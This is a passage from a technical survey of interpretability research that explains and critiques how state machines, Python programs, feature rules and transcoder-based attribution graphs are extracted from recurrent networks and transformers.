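Extraction doesn't need a state space. Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023), in *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*, had already used L* and a related algorithm with ordinary test strings as equivalence queries. They won the competition described in *TAYSIR Competition* (Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), in which most of the networks were recurrent and two were transformers. They extracted a two-state automaton from the first transformer, which had one block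 and was trained to classify strings. The second was a language model with eight blocks that output decimal numbers, so they sorted the outputs into 20 intervals and extracted a Moore machine with 1,412 states.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) derives the recurrent network algebraically instead of training it. The network computes the softmax attention of a one-layer transformer by reading the tokens in order and updating a running total of the exponentiated scores and a running weighted average of the values. The paper's formula then divides by the total again, apparently by mistake, since the average is already normalised. Without that extra division, the method reproduces attention exactly, so there are no imitation errors. But the scores depend on the query from the last position, so each new token requires another pass through the string.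 A recurrent network that read the string only once would need separate totals for every possible last token.

### From state machines to Python: MIPS

A state machine's transitions can follow a simple rule that is hard to see in a long table. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a method that turns a trained recurrent network into a state machine and then into Python.

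MIPS first searches for a small recurrent network that solves the task without errors on test data. It then simplifies the weights by changing the coordinates of the hidden state, without changing the outputs, and rounds weights that are very close to whole numbers. Next it collects the hidden vectors, groups them into clusters, and tries to interpret each cluster as a set of bits or integers. For example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 can represent the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5, because each value is 1.5 times its integer plus 0.2. This turns the network into a set of lookup tables, and symbolic regression searches for short formulas that reproduce them.

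For binary addition, the hidden vectors formed four clusters, which MIPS read as two bits. With s and t as the next bits of the two numbers, the program's update is, in condensed form:

```
new_sum   = carry ^ s ^ t
new_carry = carry + s + t > 1
```

The symbol ^ gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. The program outputs the sum bit, so it is a Moore machine with four states. Adding 3 and 1, lowest digit first, gives:

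| Bits read | Sum bit | Carry bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |

Reading the sum bits from last to first gives 100, which is binary for 4. This is the carrying method children learn for decimal addition. Michaud and colleagues used the verification language Dafny to prove that the program adds all ten-bit numbers correctly. The proof covers the program, and extending it to the network would require showing that the two always agree.

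MIPS produced a perfect program for 32 of 62 tasks. The researchers had excluded tasks on which training failed, so the 30 failures arose in the translation. MIPS handled binary addition but not addition in bases 3 to 7, and running totals modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8. In some cases, noise put a few wrong integers into the lookup table, so no simple formula fitted it. In others, such as finding the most frequent number, the network used continuous quantities that don't form clusters. Interpreting clusters as bits also takes a lot of computation, because MIPS tries every assignment of clusters to bit patterns, and the number of assignments grows from 24 for two bits to about 21 trillion for four.

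Formulas can describe state machines that are too large to list state by state. A table for running totals needs a state for every possible total, but the extracted program needs only one variable. It sets the variable to 884, subtracts each input from it, and outputs 884 minus the variable, which equals the running total. The Discrete Transformer later applied symbolic regression to transformers.

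Other researchers extract machines to use them. Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026), in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, build machines that rewrite one string as another, for example "run" as "runs". They train a recurrent network to encourage separate clusters, turn the clusters into states, and split any states with conflicting transitions, as Weiss and colleagues did. On word inflection, their Tajik machine matched a handwritten one at 93.8% accuracy, but their Tagalog machine reached only 38.3%, compared with 77.8% for the handwritten one. Ginn and colleagues score the machines against the correct words, so these figures measure accuracy on the task rather than faithfulness to the network.

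### Exact comparison and the number of states

A search over pairs of states can compare two machines. It begins with the two start states, follows every symbol in both machines at once, and records each new pair it reaches. Machines with m and n states have at most m × n pairs, so the search must end. If the two states in a pair have different outputs, the path to that pair is a string on which the machines differ. If every pair has matching outputs, the machines agree on every string. For the two-state hypothesis and the correct machine for repeated "01", the search finds the string 11 at the fourth pair.

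An analyst can therefore check exactly whether an extracted machine recognizes the target language, or whether two networks yielded the same machine. As with Parity, neither check guarantees that a machine matches the network it came from.

State machines are limited because they need a separate state for every difference in the past input that could matter later. Checking brackets nested up to four deep takes only six states, one for each depth from zero to four and a reject state. But copying a string of ten different letters takes at least one state for each possible string, and there are about 19 trillion of them. By contrast, the extracted RASP program for copying needs only two select operations.

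Any transformer with fixed numerical precision has an equivalent finite automaton. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that for some languages, even the smallest such automaton is doubly exponentially larger than the transformer. A doubly exponential function such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ grows from about 4 billion at n = 5 to 18 quintillion at n = 6. The paper also proves that deciding whether two transformers accept the same language takes at least doubly exponential time in the worst case, under standard assumptions. Exact equivalence queries are therefore impractical for transformers in general, although they may be much easier for a particular trained model.

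The number of states can also depend on how thoroughly one tests for errors. For one recurrent network in the competition, Muškardin and colleagues found an eight-state machine that made no errors on the competition's data, but stronger testing produced a machine with ten states. For another network, a 200-state machine had an error rate of 0.12%, and a 7,708-state machine still had an error rate of 0.075%. A machine that large can still serve as a fast substitute for the network, but a person can't read it as an explanation.

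Weighted automata, whose transitions carry numbers, are better suited to language models because they can assign a probability to each string. Agarwal and colleagues propose building one from a table of the network's outputs for every combination of a prefix and a suffix up to a chosen length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a limit of two tokens each for prefixes and suffixes, the table would have about 6 quintillion entries. Because the table would be so large, they have not yet applied the method to a real transformer.

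## Attention heads in language models replaced by code and rules

A whole pretrained language model is too large for the methods that extract programs or state machines, but a single attention head is more manageable. MAPS, described above, identified what many heads copy but not when they attend to a token. Two later methods address that gap. One writes a Python function that reproduces a head's attention pattern, and the other finds rules for when each feature of a head's output is active.

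### A program for every head

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had a language model write programs for all 1,664 attention heads in four models: BERT-base, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama 1.1B and Llama-3.2 3B. Each program receives only the text of a sentence. It returns a grid of attention weights, with one row for each attending token and one column for each token it could attend to. The procedure has five steps:

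1. Run the model on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories, and record every head's attention weights.
2. For each head, select the largest 2.5% of the weights, list them as pairs of tokens in a prompt, and ask a language model, such as Claude Sonnet 4, for a Python function that reproduces the pattern.
3. Run the function and compare its grids with the real ones, using a symmetrical relative of the KL divergence. Show the language model the best and worst cases and ask for one revision.
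4. Keep whichever version does better on sentences held back for this purpose.
5. Collect all the programs written for a model in a library, and find the best one in it for each head.

The prompt for head 1 in layer 0 of GPT-2 small includes a sentence in which "He", "me" and "smile" each attend to themselves, with weights of 1.000, 0.999 and 0.993 respectively. A function that makes every token attend to itself would fit these examples closely. The library came from fewer than 4,000 candidate programs and cost about $150, or 9 cents per head.

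Hayes, Andreas and Li, in *Filtering Attention Heads through Automable Interpretability Experiments*, show three short programs from an earlier stage of the project. One makes each token attend to the next, and another spreads attention over the punctuation still to come. The third follows the grammar of the sentence. In condensed form, it reads:

```
for word in parse(sentence):
    for child in word.children:
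        attention[word + 1, child + 1] = 1
        attention[child + 1, word + 1] = 1
attention[first, first] = 1
attention[last, first] = 1
divide each row by its sum
```

The parser links each word to the words that depend on it. In "dogs chase cats", both nouns attend to "chase", and "chase" divides its attention equally between them. The "+ 1" skips the special token at the start.

A reader can also find a mistake in the code without running it. The code treats each word as one token, so once the tokenizer has split a word in two, every later link points to the wrong place. Not all of the program is readable, though, because the parser comes from spaCy, a language-processing library, and is itself a trained statistical model.

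### Intersection over union on three tokens

Hayes and colleagues measure how well a program fits a head by intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = Σ min(A_ij, Â_ij) / Σ max(A_ij, Â_ij)

A is the head's grid, Â is the program's, and both sums run over all pairs of positions. The table below compares the weights of a hypothetical head in a GPT-style model on "Tom ran home" with those of two simple programs. Each cell lists the attention to "Tom", "ran" and "home".

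| Attending token | Head | "First token" program | "Previous token" program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| ran | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| home | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Sum of the smaller entries | | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Sum of the larger entries | | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| IoU | | 0.76 | 0.54 |

The "previous token" program misdescribes this head but still scores 0.54. The first token can attend only to itself, so every program gets the first row right. In the second row, the previous token is also the first token. Matches in these two rows affect the score less in longer sentences.

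IoU is a stricter measure than the share of attention that a program puts in the right places. Every row sums to 1 in both grids, so the two sums in the formula add up to twice the number of tokens. If the share is s, the IoU is therefore s/(2 − s). An IoU of 69% means that about 82% of the attention is in the right place, and an IoU of 40% means about 57%.

### Programs that fit other heads better

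Hayes and colleagues matched each head with the best program in the library and report an average IoU of 69% for GPT-2 small, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B. Fits were worst for BERT, whose tokens can attend in both directions. In all the models, a substantial share of heads scored below 40%.

For two of the models, an appendix compares the best program in the library with the one written for the head in question. Its averages for the best programs are lower than those in the main text:

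| Model | Program written for the head | Best program in the library | Heads with a better program from another head |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 46% | 61% | 138 of 144 |
| TinyLlama | 28% | 67% | 703 of 704 |

The language model was thus poor at describing the particular head it was shown, but it produced a useful collection of common patterns. Matching these patterns to heads relied heavily on the search through the library. Many of the patterns are simple. In GPT-2, programs that attend mainly to the first token fit a large share of the heads well.

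Hayes and colleagues suggest that larger models are easier to describe because each of their heads has a narrower role. The results in the table give some reason to doubt this. Programs written for TinyLlama's own heads fit much worse than those written for GPT-2's, and TinyLlama scores higher only after the search. Because there is one program per head, TinyLlama's library is almost five times as large, which gives each head more chances of a good match. The appendix also describes Llama-3B's scores as generally moderate compared with GPT-2's, which is hard to reconcile with the higher average.

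### Putting the programs into the model

The replacement test substitutes the program's grid for the head's attention weights while the model runs, but keeps the head's value-output matrix. The program therefore determines which tokens the head attends to, while the trained weights still determine what it copies from them. For a head that copies names, the code might reproduce the attention to earlier names, but it would not show that the head then makes those names more likely.

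Hayes and colleagues replaced the best-fitting heads first. Replacing 25% of heads raised perplexity on TinyStories by 16% on average. Because the programs also came from TinyStories, the researchers tried six multiple-choice tests of science and common sense as well. They found no significant loss with up to 30–40% of heads replaced. However, each test had 200 questions, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points, and a small loss could have gone unnoticed.

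As a control, the researchers sorted the library into six categories and replaced each chosen head with a random program from a different category than its best match. With a quarter of its heads replaced, TinyLlama scored 25.5% on both SciQ and ARC-Easy, two science tests on which guessing gives about 25%. The categories overlapped more than intended, so some of the random programs may have resembled the best matches. That would make the control milder, which strengthens the result. A simple positional pattern raised perplexity even more, by over 1,000% when it replaced just 5% of TinyLlama's heads.

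These controls show that arbitrary attention patterns harm a model's performance. They don't establish that the model needs the patterns in the programs, because a wrong program both removes a head's usual contribution and makes the head copy from tokens it would normally give little attention, which passes the wrong information to later layers.

Setting the same heads to zero would be a fairer comparison. If that did about as little harm as replacing them with programs, the replacement test might show only that these heads are dispensable. Hayes and colleagues cite earlier work in which many heads could be removed. They also suggest that an effect like pruning explains why some models answered slightly more questions correctly after a few replacements.

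### Why the easiest heads to fit may matter least

Many heads in language models put most of their attention on the first token, which often has a value vector close to zero. Since a head's output is a weighted average of value vectors, such a head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied 14 models and found that, on average, they could zero more than 12% of heads while keeping accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, within one percentage point of the original. They chose the heads separately for each input, because a head can be inactive on one text and active on another. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that removing a single head with strong attention to the start token consistently has little effect on MMLU performance.

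Such heads are easy to describe in code because the rule "attend to the first token" predicts most of their attention correctly. They therefore tend to be replaced early when heads are ordered by IoU. Attention to the first token is an imperfect sign that a head is inactive, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that the size of the head's output was usually a better sign.

A program can have a high IoU even if it removes all of a head's output. Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.95 and the subject of the sentence the remaining 0.05, and the first token's value vector is zero. Everything the head adds to the residual stream then comes from the subject. A program that puts all its weight on the first token has an IoU of 0.95/1.05, or about 90%, on this row, but its output is zero, so replacing the head with it is the same as deleting the head.

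Hayes and colleagues defend IoU by showing that replacing a head with a program tended to raise perplexity less when the pair's IoU was higher, with a rank correlation above 0.9 in magnitude for every model. This makes IoU a good guide to which replacements are safe. But a replacement can be safe because the program is right or because the head has little effect, and the correlation may reflect both. A more informative test would start with the heads whose deletion does the most harm and measure how much of that harm each program prevents.

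### Rules derived from the weights

*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, by Friedman, Bhaskar, Wettig and Chen (2025), describes units smaller than a head. The researchers trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the output of each head in GPT-2 small to split that output into up to 2,048 features. They then looked for rules that predict when each feature is active. Methods that connect sparse features in graphs usually take the attention pattern on a given text as fixed, but these rules are also meant to explain the pattern.

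The derivation starts by writing each vector that enters the head as a sum of sparse features. Let d_k be the direction of input feature k and f_k(x_i) its activation at position i, so that x_i is approximately Σ_k f_k(x_i) d_k. Let u be the direction that the autoencoder uses to detect one output feature. At position t, the activation of that feature is

σ(Σ_i a_ti Σ_k f_k(x_i) × value(k)), where value(k) = d_k W_V uᵀ

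The attention weights a_ti come from a softmax over scores, and each score is also a sum over features:

score_ti = Σ_q Σ_k f_q(x_t) f_k(x_i) × attn(q, k), where attn(q, k) = d_q W_QK d_kᵀ

These two numbers correspond to the two tables of an attention-only model, with sparse features in place of tokens. The first, value(k), measures how much attending to feature k activates the output feature. The second, attn(q, k), measures how strongly a position with feature q attends to a position with feature k. If both are positive, they form a skip-gram rule that the output feature tends to be active when k occurred earlier and q is present now.

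The researchers' main example is a feature from the first layer that is active in texts such as "If that's his attitude, then". In that layer, input features correspond to tokens. The highest-scoring pairs are:

| Earlier token | Value score | Present token | Attention score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If | 0.139 | then | 0.132 | 0.0183 |
| If | 0.139 | Then | 0.089 | 0.0124 |
| If | 0.139 | you | 0.088 | 0.0122 |
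| Both | 0.108 | én | 0.076 | 0.0082 |

The rule "If ... then" ranks first. Suppose that the features for "If" and "then" each have an activation of 5 and that all other scores are zero. The score from "then" to "If" is 5 × 5 × 0.132 = 3.3. The text has seven tokens, so the softmax gives "If" a weight of 0.82. The output feature then receives 0.82 × 5 × 0.139 = 0.57, but it would receive nothing if "If" were not in the text.

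Other features need longer lists of rules. One feature about cars is active when "vehicle", "vehicles" or "truck" appeared earlier and the current token is a word such as "sober", "cruise" or "seat". Each rule is easy to read, and the feature should be active if any of them applies.

### Finding a hundred rules among 600 million

The input autoencoder has 24,576 features, which form about 604 million pairs. For each output feature, the researchers took the 100 input features with the highest value scores and the 100 best partners for each, leaving 10,000 candidate pairs. They ranked these either by the product in the table or by a gradient that estimates, from a small set of texts, how much each pair affects the output feature.

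The rules were tested on 100 features from each of the 144 heads. Half of the test texts were those on which the feature was most active, and the rest were random texts on which it was inactive. Precision is the share of predicted activations that were real, and recall is the share of real activations that the rules predicted. Both were fairly good, and the fit improved with more rules. Around 100 rules were enough to describe a majority of features well. Ranking by gradient gave higher recall with fewer rules than ranking by weights, but lower precision.

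If every output feature needed a hundred rules, the heads of GPT-2 small would need about 29 million in total, roughly as many as they have weights. The translation therefore doesn't give a shorter description of the attention layers as a whole, but it still helps someone who wants to understand one feature, because a rule is far easier to read than a weight.

The precision figures are also inflated. A random text on which a feature is inactive seldom resembles the texts that activate it, so the test seldom exposes a rule that is too broad. The researchers acknowledge this. They also count precision as perfect when a set of rules predicts no activations. Half of the test examples are active, whereas a sparse feature is normally active on few tokens. Rules that catch 90% of activations and give false alarms on 10% of inactive tokens would have 90% precision on the balanced test, but under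 1% for a feature that is active on one token in 1,000.

Ranking by weights can also mislead because large weights can connect two features that never interact on real text. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that this happens because many features have to share the same few dimensions. "Both ... én" in the table may be an example, since it's hard to see why that pair of tokens would signal the same thing as "If ... then". The gradient ranking should filter out many such rules, because a pair that never occurs in the sample texts has no effect on the gradients.

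Features in later layers needed more rules, and the rules predicted them less well. The researchers suggest that the underlying sparse features may be part of the cause. Rules in later layers are also harder to read, because beyond the first layer the input features no longer correspond to single tokens. To understand a rule such as "[feature 812] ... [feature 4,090]" (the numbers are made up), a reader must first work out what the two features mean, usually from example texts.

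Hayes and colleagues found the opposite trend in GPT-2, where programs fitted the later layers better. The two results are compatible because a program can score well by predicting where a head attends, even if most of that attention goes to the first token, while a rule has to predict one specific feature of what the head adds.

### Words that switch a feature off

A skip-gram rule can fail when another token draws attention away from the token in the rule. One first-layer feature is active at the end of web addresses, through the rule ":// ... com", but not when the address contains "twitter". From "com", "twitter" has a higher attention score than "://" (0.097 against 0.079), but its value score is −0.007, compared with 0.119 for "://". The researchers call this an absence rule, because the feature is active only if the distracting token is absent.

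The addresses "http://video.com" and "http://twitter.com" have five tokens each. Suppose again that the relevant features have an activation of 5 and all other scores are zero.

| | Weight on "://" | Weight on "twitter" | Input to the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| http://video.com | 0.64 | | 0.38 |
| http://twitter.com | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.18 |

The negative value score accounts for only 0.02 of the drop. The rest occurs because "twitter" takes attention away from "://". A negative bias of 0.2 in the autoencoder would then be enough to make the feature inactive.

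Someone who sees only the texts that activate this feature would probably label it "end of a web address" and miss the exception. The rule comes from the weights, so it can reveal what is missing from those texts. The researchers looked for a distractor for each feature's best skip-gram rule. They report in one place that over a quarter of first-layer features have one, and in another that over a third do. Across all layers, they report that a majority of features have one, and the share grows with depth.

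The distractor was present in 5% to 25% of the texts that matched the skip-gram rule, depending on the layer. To test whether distractors suppress features, the researchers added the distractor to the start of texts that activated first-layer features. Average activation fell, and it fell further with each extra copy. This is better evidence than the weights alone because it comes from running the model.

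They also found a few counting rules, in which a feature depends on how often a token occurs. One feature in head 10 of layer 0 tends to be more active when "games" appears several times. A head can count this way by dividing its attention between the start token and every copy of the word. If the attention scores are equal, one copy gets 1/2 of the attention, two copies together get 2/3 and three get 3/4. This resembles the trick in the RASP histogram program. The researchers have no automatic method for finding counting rules.

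### What code and rules can each express

| | Python programs | Rules over features |
|---|---|---|
| Describe | where one head attends | when one feature of a head's output is active |
| Come from | examples of attention weights | the model's weights, with some texts for ranking |
| Take as input | the text | sparse features at two positions |
| Test | IoU, then replacement in the running model | precision and recall |

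Python can express more than a list of skip-gram rules can. The punctuation program shown by Hayes and colleagues, for example, explicitly makes a token attend to itself as a fallback when no punctuation follows. In the model, a head can get the same effect by giving one kind of token a higher score than another. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, a tool for studying attention heads, say they don't yet know how often heads do this, because they have examined only one pair of tokens at a time. Absence rules describe one case of this competition between tokens, but a list of skip-gram rules can't state an order of priority.

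A program whose only input is the text has trouble with heads that respond to information from earlier layers. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 attended from the "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". Luger and colleagues traced this to an earlier head, which had copied features about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to the position of "a". The later head tends to link places that don't belong together. When the researchers changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. A rule that connects a Zambia feature with an Ivory Coast feature can describe this directly, whereas a program would have to recompute what the earlier head did.

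One head can also have several unrelated behaviours. Another head in the same model attends from "776" to "1" in the year 1776, between the pieces of long words, and between line breaks. Rules can assign these behaviours to different output features, but a program for the whole head needs a branch for each. The program can include only behaviours that appear in the examples it is based on, so one based on children's stories might well miss how the head handles years such as 1776.

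A description can be too general even when it is based on the right examples. The attention patterns and the interacting features both suggested that this head joins the two halves of any year from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues tested each year, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. A program or rule inferred from a few dates would probably miss this cutoff.

Code is easier to check than rules because it can run inside the model in place of the head. This test can expose a program that looks right but leaves out what matters, as long as the results are also compared with those from deleting the head. The researchers scored their rules only on whether a feature was active, not on how active it was. The rules would need to predict the strength of every output feature of a head before they could replace it in the model.

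The rules also simplify attention scores. They treat each token's score as if it depended on a single feature, although the real score adds up contributions from every pair of features at the two positions. For example, the meaning of "if" might increase the attention it gets from "then", but being too far back might cancel that increase. The researchers propose training sparse features on the queries and keys themselves. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) does this with GPT-2, using one set of features for the queries and one for the keys. It reconstructs the full attention score from about 10 to 20 active features per token in each set, instead of picking out single pairs.

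## Language models rebuilt from sparse features

The programs and rules for attention heads leave out the feed-forward layers. The exact word tables did not work for those layers either, because neurons are nonlinear. Researchers can avoid this problem by replacing each feed-forward layer with a network of sparse features. They have applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model.

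### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the vector it receives, so it shows which features are present at one point in the model but not how a layer computes them. Even with one autoencoder trained on the vectors entering a feed-forward layer and another on those leaving it, researchers still have to trace an input feature's effect on an output feature through thousands of neurons. That effect varies with the text because different texts activate different neurons.

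Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, instead trained transcoders, which read a feed-forward layer's input and predict its output:

z = ReLU(x W_enc + b_enc)

TC(x) = z W_dec + b_dec

Training minimises ‖feedforward(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁. A sparse autoencoder has the same objective, except that its target is the vector x itself instead of the layer's output. The transcoder is a much wider feed-forward layer in which few neurons are active at once.

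Each feature i has an encoder vector e_i, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector d_i, which it adds to the stream. Its direct contribution to a feature j in a later layer, at the same position, is

z_i × (d_i · e_j)

Only the first factor depends on the text. The second is a fixed number, so an analyst can look for everything that could activate a feature, as well as what activated it in one text. To test this, Dunefsky and colleagues tried to identify features in GPT-2 small without seeing any text that activated them. One feature's connections led back to surnames, years, an opening bracket and a semicolon. From these, the researchers correctly guessed that it responds to semicolons in citations, such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

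Transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders with equally few active features when they replaced one layer at a time in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. The comparison slightly favoured transcoders because the researchers had tuned the learning rate for them. In a blind rating of 50 random features of each kind, the researchers could interpret 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features, which is too small a difference to matter. The main advantage of transcoders is therefore that their connections are easier to trace.

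### One feature for several layers

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaced all the feed-forward layers of a model. When each layer has its own transcoder, the same concept often appears as a chain of similar features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", one path had seven steps, all about Copenhagen.

Their cross-layer transcoder avoids this repetition. A feature still reads the stream at one layer, but it can write to the output of that feed-forward layer and every later one. If a_k contains the feature activations at layer k, the predicted output of layer n is

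ŷ_n = Σ_{k≤n} a_k W_dec^{k→n}

The researchers trained all the layers together, minimising the squared error summed over layers plus a sparsity penalty. Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5%. Their largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%. They estimate that training a transcoder for an open model with 9 billion parameters would take about 3,800 hours on one H100 processor.

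In the full replacement test, the transcoder replaces every feed-forward layer at once, while the attention heads run as usual. In the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same in 50% of cases. The test included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Excluding confident predictions makes the test harder, but excluding mistakes probably makes it easier, so agreement on ordinary text could be quite different. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a replacement of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, but on prompts chosen for a particular study.

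### Making the replacement exact for one prompt

A replacement that disagrees with the model half the time can't reliably explain a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention weights, its normalisation divisors and the output of every feed-forward layer.
2. They fix the attention weights and divisors at the recorded values.
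3. At each layer and position, they subtract the transcoder's prediction from the recorded output and add the difference back as a constant, called an error term.
4. They trace the effects between features. Everything between one feature and the next is now linear, so each direct effect is the source feature's activation multiplied by a weight that is fixed for this prompt.

The result is an attribution graph. Its nodes are the tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible next tokens, and its edges are the direct effects. The edges leading into a feature add up to its total input. For example, a "Texas" feature with an input of 3.0 might receive 2.0 from a "Dallas" feature (an activation of 4 multiplied by a weight of 0.5), 0.4 from other features and tokens, and 0.6 from error terms.

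Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers keep only the most influential nodes and edges. This typically removes 90% of the nodes and about 20% of the explained behaviour. They then name the remaining features, mainly based on the texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.

The local replacement gives exactly the original output regardless of how good the transcoder is. Even a transcoder that always predicted zero would give an exact result, because the error terms would then contain the entire output of every feed-forward layer.

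### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model could have memorised the answer or worked out the state first. In the attribution graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate features that promote naming a capital. The "Texas" features and the features for naming a capital then promote "Austin". The model also uses a shortcut that skips working out the state.

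The graph describes the replacement, so the researchers tested it by changing feature activations in the original model:

| Change in the original model | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "say a capital" weakens, but "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model gives an answer that isn't a capital |
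| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The researchers took the California features from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". This swap is the strongest evidence for the intermediate step because it produced the specific answer the graph predicts, which random damage to the model would be unlikely to do.

Lindsey and colleagues present this as one of their successes. They estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

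### Error terms and intervention tests

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph the features explain. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' input, weighted by each node's importance, that comes from features and tokens instead of error terms. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the tokens. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the scores were:

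| | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate transcoder per layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

With the cross-layer transcoder, 39% of the influence on this output therefore starts at error terms. The two kinds of transcoder differ much more on the second score because unexplained input adds up along a path, so longer paths lose more. If features explain 80% of the input at every step, 64% can be traced back through two steps but only 41% through four.

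The share can be much worse on unusual text. When Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace the source of the refusal.

To test the graphs more broadly, they removed each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how later features changed in the original model. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.72. They also made the same changes in the original and local replacement models. One layer later, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so short stretches of a graph are more trustworthy than long chains.

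Some of the agreement in these tests is automatic. With attention fixed, a direct effect between two features follows from the same weights that the graph uses, so only the indirect effects and the final output test the graph. To change the output, the researchers often had to push features to negative values instead of only setting them to zero.

In one arithmetic example, Haiku correctly computed 36 + 59 as 95. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 in the last digit. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should then have given 92, from adding 6 and 6, but the model answered 91. The graph identified features that affect the last digit, but it didn't fully predict how the model would compute that digit from the remaining features.

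### What is lost by being exact

| | Full replacement | Local replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | any text | one prompt |
| Attention | computed as usual | fixed at the recorded values |
| Transcoder errors | accumulate across layers | cancelled by constants |
| Same top token as the original | 50% in the 18-layer test | always |

The constants stay fixed when other parts of the computation change. If an analyst removes the "Dallas" feature in the numerical example above, the local replacement still includes the 0.6 from error terms. In the original model, whatever produced that 0.6 might also have depended on "Dallas".

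Error terms can also hide a mismatch between a transcoder and its model. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edited one fact in a model and kept the transcoder trained on the original model. On prompts about that fact, the replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3, but completeness fell by only about 0.06. Neither score changed much on prompts about related, unedited facts. The error terms had absorbed what the transcoder could no longer represent, and further training on general text did not restore the replacement score.

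The fixed weights between features apply to every text, but their use as a general description without error terms is limited because large weights can mislead, as with the rules for attention heads. Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the largest weights connect features that were never active together in their data. Ranking connections by how often both features are active together makes them more readable, although it can miss a feature that keeps another one inactive. The weights were clearest in the narrow domain of two-digit addition, where most connections between active features made sense.

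### Attention and the choice of features

As in the attention-only models, a graph built with fixed attention weights doesn't explain why the model attends where it does. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, the graph traces the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show how the model matches the two "Aunt"s, which is the main step in an induction head. Ameisen and colleagues had the same problem with a multiple-choice question, where the graph didn't explain how the model identified the correct option.

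In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explain attention patterns through interactions between features and add this information to the graphs. The explanations are not always simple, because several heads may contribute to the same computation. The research group OpenMOSS has since built Complete Replacement Models, which also replace attention with interpretable parts. Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring features, has used them to redo the Dallas graph.

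Another option is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) retrains GPT-2 so that its heads attend to fewer positions. An analyst then needs 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the influence between features. The resulting graphs are simpler, but they describe the retrained model, and the original GPT-2 may work differently.

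A second criticism is that the graph depends on which features the transcoder happened to learn. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and larger transcoders had even narrower features. Grouping features by hand works around this, but it makes the final diagram depend on the analyst too.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues trace circuits directly through the model's own neurons instead of learned features. They report that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features. *ADAG* (2026) adds automatic grouping and descriptions to this approach. Because the model runs unchanged, there are no reconstruction errors to account for. But in tests by Ameisen and colleagues, neurons scored well below transcoder features on interpretability,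 even when the researchers counted only strong activations. A graph of neurons may therefore match the model more closely but be harder to read.

### Shortcuts in the replacement

Olah (2025) and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raise the most serious objection, which is that a transcoder may get the right output by a different method than the original model uses.

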